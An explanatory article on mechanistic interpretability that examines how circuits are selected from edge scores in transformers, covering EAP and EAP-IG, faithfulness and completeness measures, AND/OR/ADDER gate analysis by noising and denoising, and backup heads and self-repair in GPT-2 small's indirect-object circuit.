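# Selecting circuits from edge scores when components interact

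## Circuits, edge scores and the selection problem

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A common unit of explanation is the circuit, a small part of the network's computation graph that reproduces a single behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Most automated methods look for circuits by scoring every connection in the graph, then using the scores to choose which connections to keep. Each score describes one connection while the rest of the network stays in some fixed state, but how well a circuit works depends on all its connections together. When connections interact, their combined effect differs from the sum of their scores.

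### The network as a graph

A transformer language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and shows that the heads within a layer run independently and add their results. After the last layer, the network converts the total into logits, one number for each possible next token, where a higher logit means a higher probability.

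Since the input of every component is a sum, one can draw a line to it from each earlier component, one line per term. These lines are the edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define the graph this way: the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and the input of a node v is the sum of the outputs of all nodes u that have an edge to v. A head in layer 0 therefore has an edge to a head in layer 9, with nothing in between. GPT-2 small, the 12-layer model on which much of this research runs, has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks but 32,491 edges. (The count comes out at that figure if each head has three separate inputs: the query and the key, which settle where the head draws information from, and the value, which settles what it copies.)

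Working with edges lets us change what one component sends to one receiver without changing what it sends to others. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare two networks. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and boosts or dampens the signal. Interventions on whole components give the same results for both networks, but interventions on single paths distinguish them.

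### Clean runs, corrupted runs and patching

The correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used sentences of this kind to work out a circuit in GPT-2 small. It measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model's average logit difference was 3.56, and it ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

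The run on this prompt is the clean run. For a corrupted run, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, say "Sally". Neither name in the first clause is then repeated, so nothing in the prompt favors one over the other, and the average logit difference on their dataset falls from 3.80 to 0.03. The choice of corruption determines what patching isolates. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, instead replaces the second "John" with the indirect object's name, which reverses the right answer. Patching can't detect computation that is the same for both prompts. For example, a head that registers only that some name should come next has the same output in both runs, so swapping one output for the other has no effect.

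This swap is called patching. One runs the model on the first prompt and saves the message on every edge. One then runs it on the second prompt, overwrites the message on a chosen edge with the saved one, lets the rest of the computation run, and records how much the logit difference changes. Researchers have also overwritten messages with zeros or with averages over a dataset. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that values from another prompt are preferable because zeros and averages push the model into states it would never reach by itself.

 

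The method in that 2023 paper starts from the output, patches the incoming edges one by one, and works backwards through those that matter. The choice of replacement values also affects evaluation. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that changing these values can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

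Patching can be done by noising, which puts corrupted values into the clean run to find what breaks the behaviour, or by denoising, which puts clean values into the corrupted run to find what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, and illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because the behaviour depends on all of them. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its saved clean output already includes the effects of everything upstream.

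### The joint effect and its tests

Let S be a set of edges. F(S) is the logit difference, averaged over prompts, when the edges in S carry clean messages and all other edges carry corrupted ones. In the procedure of Hanna and colleagues, the model runs on the clean prompt and each node v receives

input(v) = Σ over edges (u,v) of [ i·z_u + (1 − i)·z′_u ],

where i is 1 if the edge is in S and 0 otherwise, z′_u is the output of u saved from the corrupted run, and z_u is its output in the current run. With every edge in S, F(all) is the clean result. With none, F(∅) is the corrupted result. The word "clean" needs a caution, because z_u is whatever u computes now, from inputs that may themselves be partly corrupted.

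Faithfulness puts F(S) on a common scale:

faithfulness(S) = (F(S) − F(∅)) / (F(all) − F(∅)).

A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model. With baselines of 3.80 and 0.03, a circuit reaches 0.85, the level Hanna and colleagues aim for, at a logit difference of about 3.23. Values above 1 are possible because some heads lower the logit difference, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model.

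A faithful circuit can still omit half of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical parallel chains of components, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One chain alone is perfectly faithful. Their completeness test removes the same components from the circuit and the full model, then compares the results. For every subset K of the circuit C, the gap |F(C∖K) − F(all∖K)| should be small. If C is the first chain and K is all of it, the circuit is left with nothing while the model still answers correctly through the second chain, so the gap is large. This problem occurs in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when the usual ones are removed. Checking every subset is infeasible because the number of subsets doubles with each added component. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition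 that takes less computation to check, under which deleting the whole circuit from the model should make the behaviour collapse.

Informally, a circuit is minimal if it contains nothing it could do without. Redundancy complicates this definition because in a circuit with both parallel chains, no single component is necessary, yet all of them belong there. Formal definitions of minimality differ in how they handle such cases.

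### Scores from gradients

The direct way to score an edge e is to noise it alone and measure F(all) − F(all∖{e}). That takes a forward pass per edge, some 32,000 of them for each batch of prompts in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, built on Nanda's idea, estimates all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass. It treats the model as locally linear and keeps the first term of a Taylor expansion:

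EAP(u,v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L(clean),

where L is the loss, here minus the logit difference, and ∇_v is its gradient with respect to the input of v. The first factor is how far the message would move under corruption, and the second is how steeply the loss responds to a small movement. A positive score marks an edge that helps the behaviour.

The estimate fails where the gradient is zero. Suppose the metric equals a signal x up to a ceiling of 1, and x is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from its original one, can't be used as the metric for the same reason. It is at its minimum on the clean run, and Syed and colleagues point out that all its gradients are zero there.

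EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, keeps the first factor and averages the second over m points between the corrupted and the clean input:

EAP-IG(u,v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1, …, m.

Here z and z′ without subscripts are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. With m = 5, their usual setting, the signal in the example takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the rest, so the score becomes 0.8, much closer to the true effect.

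EAP-IG interpolates the input embeddings. As they move, all the messages in the network change together, generally along curved paths, so an EAP-IG score is not an exact integral of the effect of moving one edge's message from its corrupted to its clean value while holding the others fixed. A variant interpolates the activations themselves, and Seth and colleagues write the EAP-IG formula in that form, but it is a different calculation and takes more compute as the model gets deeper.

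### Faithfulness across circuit sizes

Comparing methods at one circuit size invites arguments about the size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, avoids this by building a circuit C_p at each of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plotting faithfulness f against the fraction p of edges kept. Two areas summarise the curve:

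CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_p) dp  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_p)| dp.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. Methods score well on it by finding components that help the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Methods score well on it by matching the full model, including the parts that hurt performance. Circuits can therefore do well on one metric and badly on the other. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports a baseline CPR of 2.49 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, which means the circuits show, on average, about two and a half times the full model's effect. Such circuits are useful for finding what promotes an answer, but they represent the full model poorly.

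Both measures have since become standard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) ranks competing methods by them, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for a new scoring rule on Llama 3.1. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that a method that correctly finds strong negative components will include them in its circuits, which lowers f and worsens its CMD. The areas also give little weight to small circuits. Sizes up to 2% of the edges, the range in which people hope to read a circuit, make up 2% of the horizontal axis, so a method could recover nothing in that range and worsen its CMD by only about 0.02. Random circuits score 0.75 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the value expected if faithfulness stays at zero until half of the edges are included.

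### Choosing the set

The selection problem is to choose a set S of at most k edges that maximizes F(S) or, if the aim is to match the model, minimizes |F(all) − F(S)|. Trying every set is infeasible, since there are about 10^788 ways to choose 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small.

Circuit discovery therefore uses a pipeline, which Nikankin and colleagues divide into scoring and selection. The scoring stage assigns each edge a number a(e), usually by EAP-IG. The selection stage then looks for a set of edges S with a high total Σ a(e), sometimes using absolute values instead of signed scores, and often requiring the edges to be connected. This total is a proxy for F(S), which the selection stage never measures. Without the connection requirement, top-k selection (keeping the k edges with the highest scores) maximises the total exactly.

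How good a stand-in the total is depends on interaction. For two edges, with all others corrupted, the interaction is

F({1,2}) − F({1}) − F({2}) + F(∅).

This is how much the effect of adding edge 2 changes once edge 1 is in place. It is zero when the effects add, positive when the two edges together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when their effects overlap. If it were zero for every pair, whatever the state of the other edges, each edge would have one fixed effect, and the k edges with the largest effects would form the best circuit.

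The effects of edges in a transformer do not simply add up. Suppose, to simplify the running example, that all the information about the repeated "John" flows from the embeddings into one head along edge 1, and from that head to the logits along edge 2. Restoring edge 1 alone has no effect, because the head's output never reaches the logits. Restoring edge 2 alone has no effect either, because the head has only corrupted input. Together they restore the behaviour, and the interaction is 3.80 − 0.03 − 0.03 + 0.03 = 3.77, the entire effect. The noising scores instead overstate the effect. Removing either edge from the full model lowers the metric by 3.77, so the two scores add up to 7.54, twice the actual effect.

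Any circuit has some of this structure, because clean information reaches the output only along an unbroken path of chosen edges. On a subject-verb agreement task, Hanna and colleagues found that when they chose 100 or 200 edges using EAP scores, so many heads had no inputs that pruning the dead ends left no circuit. Better estimates of each score do not remove the difficulty. Mueller and colleagues observe that even exact patching measures each edge independently and may mispredict the effect of changing many edges together. A noising score also measures an edge's effect with all the other edges clean, while a circuit of 1% of the edges has to work with the other 99% corrupted.

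A selection procedure can optimise its own objective, for instance by finding the connected set with the highest total score, without choosing edges that reproduce the behaviour together. Only measuring F(S) can show whether they do. In early experiments, Nikankin and colleagues raised the total score well above what a greedy search achieved, but faithfulness did not rise significantly.

Faithfulness cannot show whether the edges are the mechanism, meaning the parts the model itself uses to produce the behaviour, as the two parallel chains show. Resemblance to a known circuit, in turn, does not guarantee faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-built indirect-object circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%.

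## Three two-edge networks with the same scores and different circuits

Two edges are enough to show how networks with identical edge scores can need different circuits. Let edges a and b carry messages into one component, whose output is the metric F. On each edge, 0 stands for the corrupted message, 1 for the clean one, and values in between for the blends at which gradient methods evaluate the network. The component combines its inputs in one of three ways:

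- AND: F = ab
- OR: F = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)
- addition: F = (a + b)/2

In all three networks F is 0 when both messages are corrupted and 1 when both are clean.

### Equal scores

EAP-IG multiplies the change in an edge's message, here 1, by an average slope. Suppose that the two messages move in step, so that a = b = t as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope of F with respect to a is b for AND, 1 − b for OR and ½ for addition, which gives edge a these scores:

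- AND: ∫₀¹ t dt = 0.5
- OR: ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = 0.5
- addition: ∫₀¹ ½ dt = 0.5

Edge b has the same score as edge a, since swapping a and b leaves each formula unchanged. But if a circuit keeps only one edge, the metric is 0 in the AND network, 1 in the OR network and 0.5 in the addition network.

| | AND | OR | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each edge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing one edge, F({a,b}) − F({b}) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
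| Effect of restoring one edge, F({a}) − F(∅) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Joint effect, F({a,b}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A selection rule that uses only the scores receives (0.5, 0.5) for all three networks, so it must return the same set of edges each time. If it returns one edge, the circuit recovers the full effect for OR, none of it for AND and half of it for addition. If it returns both, the circuit is faithful for all three networks but has one more edge than OR requires. A different threshold or an exact solver can't help, because the scores don't distinguish the networks. Checking the total doesn't expose the problem either, because the two scores always add up to 1, the correct joint effect of both edges.

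The tie does not depend on these particular formulas, because scores integrated along the path always add up to F(all) − F(∅), and a component that treats its two inputs alike must give them equal shares. Chen and colleagues build AND and OR from ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Two heads each output 1 when active, and their sum x goes through ReLU(x − 1) for AND or 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for OR. Along the path, x rises from 0 to 2. The AND network has a slope of 1 over the second half of the path and the OR network over the first half, so each edge again scores 0.5.

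Economists know this kind of score from the problem of dividing a shared cost. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies integrated gradients with the Aumann-Shapley value, a rule that charges each participant its marginal cost, averaged along a straight path. The older Shapley value averages a participant's contribution over all the orders in which the participants could arrive. For multilinear functions, which are linear in each variable separately, the two coincide, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) points out. All three networks above are multilinear. Edge a either arrives first, and contributes its restoration effect, or arrives second, and contributes its removal effect. The score is the mean of the two. Their difference is

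[F({a,b}) − F({b})] − [F({a}) − F(∅)] = F({a,b}) − F({a}) − F({b}) + F(∅),

which is the interaction. Averaging therefore throws away exactly the number that separates AND from OR.

Plain EAP, which uses only the slope at the clean end, scores each edge 1 in the AND network, 0 in the OR network and 0.5 in the additive network. This separates the three networks, but it makes both OR edges look worthless. EAP-IG in its usual five-step form also separates them, scoring AND edges 0.6 and OR edges 0.4, because its sample points are skewed toward the clean end. That gap is a discretisation error that shrinks with more steps. It can't be used to identify an AND edge, because an additive edge with a weight of 0.6 would get the same score.

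### What noising and denoising each find

Heimersheim and Nanda used AND and OR gates to explain why noising and denoising give different answers. Chen and colleagues added a third gate, ADDER, and built a discovery procedure on the three. Each of their gates consists of a receiver component and the senders with edges into it. In an AND gate, the receiver has its effect on the output only if every sender is in place. In an OR gate, any one sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own share, so each removal reduces the effect.

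Corrupting one edge of an AND gate breaks it, so noising finds every AND edge. Corrupting one edge of an OR gate changes nothing while the other edge still carries the clean message, so noising one edge at a time misses every OR edge. Denoising one edge at a time finds OR edges but misses AND edges, because one clean message switches on an OR gate but not an AND gate. ADDER edges have an effect under both noising and denoising.

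How much a method misses also depends on whether its earlier decisions affect its later ones. EAP estimates each edge's effect with all other edges clean, so under noising it finds neither edge of an OR gate. ACDC, the 2023 method that works backwards from the output, removes edges one at a time and leaves them removed. It removes the first OR edge because the second is enough to preserve the behaviour, but then has to keep the second, so the search order determines which edge survives. EdgePruning learns a mask over all edges at once. It also tends to keep a single OR edge, because the behaviour requires only one and the method favours small circuits. Which edge it keeps depends on the mask's starting values. Under denoising, ACDC and EdgePruning recover one edge of an AND gate in the same arbitrary way, and EAP recovers none.

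From these patterns Chen and colleagues derive the smallest edge sets that pass each of two tests. A minimal faithful circuit contains all AND edges, all ADDER edges and one edge from each OR gate. A minimal complete circuit contains all OR edges, all ADDER edges and one edge from each AND gate. The completeness test deletes a set from the model, so a set can pass even if it produces none of the metric on its own. In the AND network above, deleting edge a takes the metric from 1 to 0, so {a} is complete even though F({a}) = 0. In the OR network, as in the two parallel chains, {a} is faithful but not complete.

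These minimal sets are correct for a single gate. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues assume for their analysis that the receiver connects directly to the output. When gates feed other gates, fewer edges can pass the deletion test than the rule requires. One of their illustrations has six edges, with two into an AND gate, two into an OR gate, and one from each of those gates into a final ADDER gate. They drop one AND edge and present the other five as the smallest complete circuit. But deleting only the two edges into the ADDER gate cuts the output off from everything upstream. Edges in series behave like an AND gate even though they have different receivers, and a definition that groups edges by receiver does not account for this.

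### Combining the two interventions

Chen and colleagues propose running each discovery method in both directions, which at most doubles the running time. Noising looks for a circuit C whose joint effect F(C) is close to F(all). Denoising looks for one where F(all∖C) is close to F(∅), meaning that the output stays corrupted even when every edge outside C is clean. The combined objective adds the two discrepancies, measured by KL divergence. ACDC then removes an edge only if the sum of the two changes stays below its threshold. EAP adds a gradient estimate from the corrupted run to the usual one from the clean run. For EdgePruning, Chen and colleagues learn two masks separately and average them, because the gradients of the two objectives can interfere when both are optimised at once.

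To label the gates, they compare the circuit from noising with the circuit from denoising:

- AND edges are in the noising circuit only.
- OR edges are in the denoising circuit only.
- ADDER edges are in both.

Assigning the labels requires keeping the two measurements separate, because adding them makes the three networks indistinguishable again, as in the opening example. An edge's two EAP estimates are 1 and 0 in the AND network, 0 and 1 in the OR network, and 0.5 and 0.5 in the addition network, so the combined score is always 1. Half of that sum is a two-point approximation to the EAP-IG integral, with one gradient from each end of the path. The combined score makes a method less likely to overlook OR edges, but it can't show that one of them would be enough.

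### Experiments on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the combination with ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, the greater-than task (completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year), and reflexive pronoun agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". They compared circuits of equal size at 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges.

After deleting each circuit, they recorded how far the output moved and how often the model still got the task right. Deleting a complete circuit should leave a high KL divergence and a low accuracy. For the indirect-object task at 1,000 edges the results were:

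| Method | KL, noising | KL, denoising | KL, combined | Accuracy, noising | Accuracy, denoising | Accuracy, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| EdgePruning | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

EAP gains the most, which is expected because it finds no OR edges under noising. With only 100 edges deleted, accuracy on this task was 0.74 for its noising circuits and 0.51 for the combined ones. The KL figures have a spread of about ±0.1, and the improvement for EdgePruning at 1,000 edges is within that spread. Denoising alone produces most of the gain in every row. This is nearly guaranteed, because the denoising objective corrupts the circuit and keeps everything else clean, which is almost the same as the deletion test. The experiment therefore shows that the search successfully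 optimizes the added term, which is weaker evidence than an improvement on an independent test would be.

Averaged over the three methods, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and both were more faithful than the denoising circuits. Because the circuits are equal in size, each redundant OR edge displaces another edge, but this evidently reduced faithfulness very little. EAP was again the exception, with combined circuits clearly more faithful than noising circuits. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the OR edges that EAP had missed entirely. However, a better gradient estimate could produce the same improvement, since Hanna and colleagues also found more faithful circuits when they replaced EAP with EAP-IG. Comparing the combined method with EAP-IG would help separate the two explanations, but the experiments used only plain EAP.

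In the preprint, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show any improvement over existing circuits without a significant gain in faithfulness, and they describe the contribution as largely theoretical. Roughly equal faithfulness is also weak evidence that two circuits are equally good. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four discovery methods, including EAP and ACDC, on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL faithfulness matched the full model's answers less often on new prompts. Some disagreement between the two measures is expected, but these rates are too high to infer much from a small difference in KL, or from the lack of one.

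The combination also made circuits more repeatable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and computed the Hamming distance between each pair, meaning the number of edges found in only one of the two circuits. On the indirect-object task at 1,000 edges, the average distance fell by 21.8 edges for ACDC, 4.7 for EAP and 89.6 for EdgePruning. Swapping one edge for another adds 2 to the distance, so these reductions amount to about 11, 2 and 45 fewer swaps. This pattern fits the OR-gate explanation, because ACDC and EdgePruning choose arbitrarily between redundant edges unless the circuit includes them all, while EAP makes no such choice. However, EdgePruning's combined mask is an average of two masks, and averaging alone would make the circuits somewhat more repeatable.

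### Does every circuit consist of these gates?

The preprint states that any circuit can be represented as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. Its most direct support is an experiment that removed one or two edges from gates found on the indirect-object task. An AND gate's effect on the output, measured in KL divergence, was 0.50 with both edges and 0.02 or 0.04 with one. An OR gate's effect fell from 0.28 to 0.27 whichever edge was removed, and an ADDER gate's fell from 0.65 to 0.32 or 0.36. With both edges removed, none of the gates had an effect. Treating these values as F gives interactions of +0.44, −0.26 and −0.03, close to the textbook pattern. But a good part of this agreement follows from the procedure, which had already sorted the edges by how they respond to noising and denoising. For a pair of edges, the difference between those responses is the interaction.

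The sorting rule labels every edge whatever the network computes, because two overlapping sets always divide their union into three parts. A label is informative only if the edges behave as the gate's definition requires, and in some simple cases they don't.

First, effects can be graded. If each of two edges alone recovers a share s of their joint effect, the interaction is 1 − 2s, which ranges from +1 to −1. At s = 0.3, removing an edge lowers the effect by 0.7 and restoring it raises the effect by 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, the edge is in the noising circuit only and counts as AND. With a cutoff of 0.2, it is in both circuits and counts as ADDER. Real redundancy is graded too. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution. Suppose the original recovers the full effect by itself, the backup recovers 0.7, and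 the two together recover no more than the original. Removing the original then lowers the effect by 0.3 and restoring it raises the effect by 1. Removing the backup changes nothing and restoring it raises the effect by 0.7. At a cutoff of 0.2, the original becomes an ADDER edge and the backup an OR edge, though they form a single redundant pair.

Effects can also cancel. If a raises the metric by 1 and b lowers it by 1, the effects add and the interaction is zero. KL divergence registers changes in either direction, so both edges enter both circuits and are labeled ADDER. An ADDER gate is defined as having its greatest effect when all its senders are in place, but this one has no effect with both in place and a large effect with either alone.

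With three or more edges, interactions can also cancel. For example, suppose a receiver computes ab plus (a OR c). Removing a from the full network lowers the output from 2 to 1, and restoring a alone raises it from 0 to 1. These equal effects make a look additive, but it has an interaction of +1 with b and −1 with c. In larger gates, the difference between an edge's noising and denoising effects is the sum of all its interactions, which can be zero even when the individual interactions are not.

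XOR, given by F = a + b − 2ab, is on when exactly one input is on, and it causes a more serious failure. Corrupting either of two clean messages changes the output from 0 to 1, and so does restoring either of two corrupted ones. By KL divergence both edges belong in both circuits, so the procedure labels them ADDER, although their interaction is −2. The path-averaged score is no better, since ∫₀¹ (1 − 2t) dt = 0 for each edge. In the conference version, Chen and colleagues concede that other gates such as XOR may exist and that intersecting the two circuits can't capture their logic. They consider the three labels sufficient because these cover all edges of the circuits their method constructs. This coverage follows from the set arithmetic, so it would hold even for a network made entirely of XOR gates.

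The proportions of the labels also vary with the discovery method. On the same model and tasks, ACDC yields nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EdgePruning yields mostly ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues say this is because EdgePruning tends to select edges with large individual effects, and the edges of an AND or OR gate share one effect. So the counts can't be used to estimate how much AND or OR logic GPT-2 small contains.

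### Matching the sizes of the two circuits

Sorting by set difference works only if the two circuits are comparable in size. If the denoising circuit is much smaller, many ADDER edges are missing from it and get labelled AND. If it is much larger, many ADDER edges get labelled OR. Chen and colleagues kept a noising circuit at 100 edges, varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140, and scored how much the supposed gates departed from their expected behaviour. Across the methods and tasks, the best ratio of noising to denoising edges was between 1.03 and 1.12, which they round to equal sizes.

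Equal circuit sizes are a workable default for these tasks but can't be right in general. For example, a network might have 10 AND edges, 2 OR edges and 10 ADDER edges. AND edges have an effect of 1 under noising and 0 under denoising, OR edges the reverse, and ADDER edges 0.5 under both. If each circuit keeps its top 12 edges, the noising circuit contains the 10 AND edges and 2 ADDER edges, while the denoising circuit contains the 2 OR edges and all 10 ADDER edges. Eight ADDER edges are then mislabeled as OR because they appear only in the denoising circuit. Labeling every edge correctly would require 20 edges in the noising circuit and 12 in the denoising circuit, but choosing those sizes requires knowing the mix of gates in advance.

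These errors matter more when later work reasons from the labels, as the same group has done in two papers. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns circuits into Boolean formulas to decide which parts of a model to edit so that it forgets harmful material but keeps other abilities. Boolean logic has no gate for partial contributions, so *CLUE* converts ADDER gates to OR in the circuit to be forgotten and to AND in the circuit to be kept. Both conversions are cautious, because switching off an OR gate means disabling every input and preserving an AND gate means keeping every input. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which are far larger than GPT-2 small, and counts the logical conflicts between the circuits of different tasks during fine-tuning. If the size mismatch has caused an additive edge to be mislabelled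 as OR, a Boolean formula treats that edge as dispensable whenever one of its neighbours remains, even though removing it would weaken the behaviour.

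## Backup heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit

In the OR network, either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the model still gave the right name after they disabled the heads that write it into the output.

### The circuit

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Nine heads, most of them in the early layers, detect at the second "John" that this name has occurred before. Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for the subject, here "John") carry that information to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. There, three name movers copy whatever name they attend to into the output, and the information from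 the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John" and towards "Mary". The name movers are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, where L9H6 means head 6 of layer 9.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, which corrupts a head's output only along chosen routes. Patching the direct route from a head to the logits measures its direct effect. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they passed a name's representation through each head's weights and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name itself was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

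The same search also found two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, with strong effects in the wrong direction. They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong answer produces a high loss in training.

### Knocking out the name movers

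Wang and colleagues knocked out all three known name movers at once to see whether they had missed any, replacing the heads' outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with these heads knocked out, heads that had barely mattered before were now the main contributors to the logit difference. The negative name movers reduced it less than before, and one of them, L10H7, now increased it.

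They kept the eight heads that now helped, belonged to no other class, and had an effect above 2%, and named them backup name movers. They describe this choice as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to the subject.

An appendix to the paper shows how much a backup head's value depends on which heads are already missing. With every head outside the circuit knocked out, the experiment removes the circuit's own heads one at a time. The circuit's logit difference starts at 2.62, lower than the 3.10 implied by the paper's faithfulness figure. Removing L9H9 and then L10H0 lowers it to 1.91, but then removing L9H6 raises it to 2.11. Removing all three name movers therefore lowers the logit difference by 0.51. Removing six backup heads after that lowers it by another 1.30, to 0.81.

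### The search for bad subsets

The full circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference, leaving a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few weaker ones, had a gap of only 0.1, so it was the better circuit if judged by faithfulness alone.

The completeness test was meant to catch this. It removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares the results. With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets to remove, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. The first two were to remove ten random subsets and to remove each class of heads in turn. The full circuit stayed close to the model in both, while the simpler circuit often fell well below it.

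The third way was a greedy search that built up a set of removed heads one at a time. At each step, it drew ten of the remaining heads at random and removed the one whose absence changed the circuit's output most. It found sets of removed heads for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. By this test, the full circuit was about as incomplete as the simpler one.

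One of the bad sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because such sets mix heads from several classes, Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what the circuit was missing. The 3.09 figure is only a lower bound on the worst gap. The search chooses each head by its effect on the circuit, without checking what the same removal does to the model, so it can easily miss worse sets.

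### Measuring self-repair

Later work called this kind of compensation self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured it for single heads on ordinary text. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so with the final normalisation held fixed, the logit of the correct next token is also a sum, with one term per component plus a constant. A head's term is its direct effect (DE).

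They then replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text and let the later layers run. The head's own term changes by ΔDE, which is usually close to −DE because the new output has little to do with the correct token. The logit as a whole changes by Δlogit. If nothing downstream reacted, the two changes would be equal, so any difference comes from the rest of the model:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

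Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components offset 60% of the loss. If the result is negative for a head with a positive direct effect, the later components contributed less to the logit without it. The measure is therefore of little use for a head that mainly acts through later heads, such as an S-inhibition head.

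Rushing and Nanda applied it to models of several families and sizes, looking at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. The models compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but seldom completely. Even for a single head, the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to more than the head's whole contribution. In the latter case, removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads, they saw no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit.

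Some of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before the model computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to its length. A head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes it longer. Removing the head shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

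If the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and ΔDE is −0.5, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale is enough to produce the whole repair in the earlier example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication.

### Copy suppression

Repair can also come from a component that normally counteracts the removed one. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, their net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the later one's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

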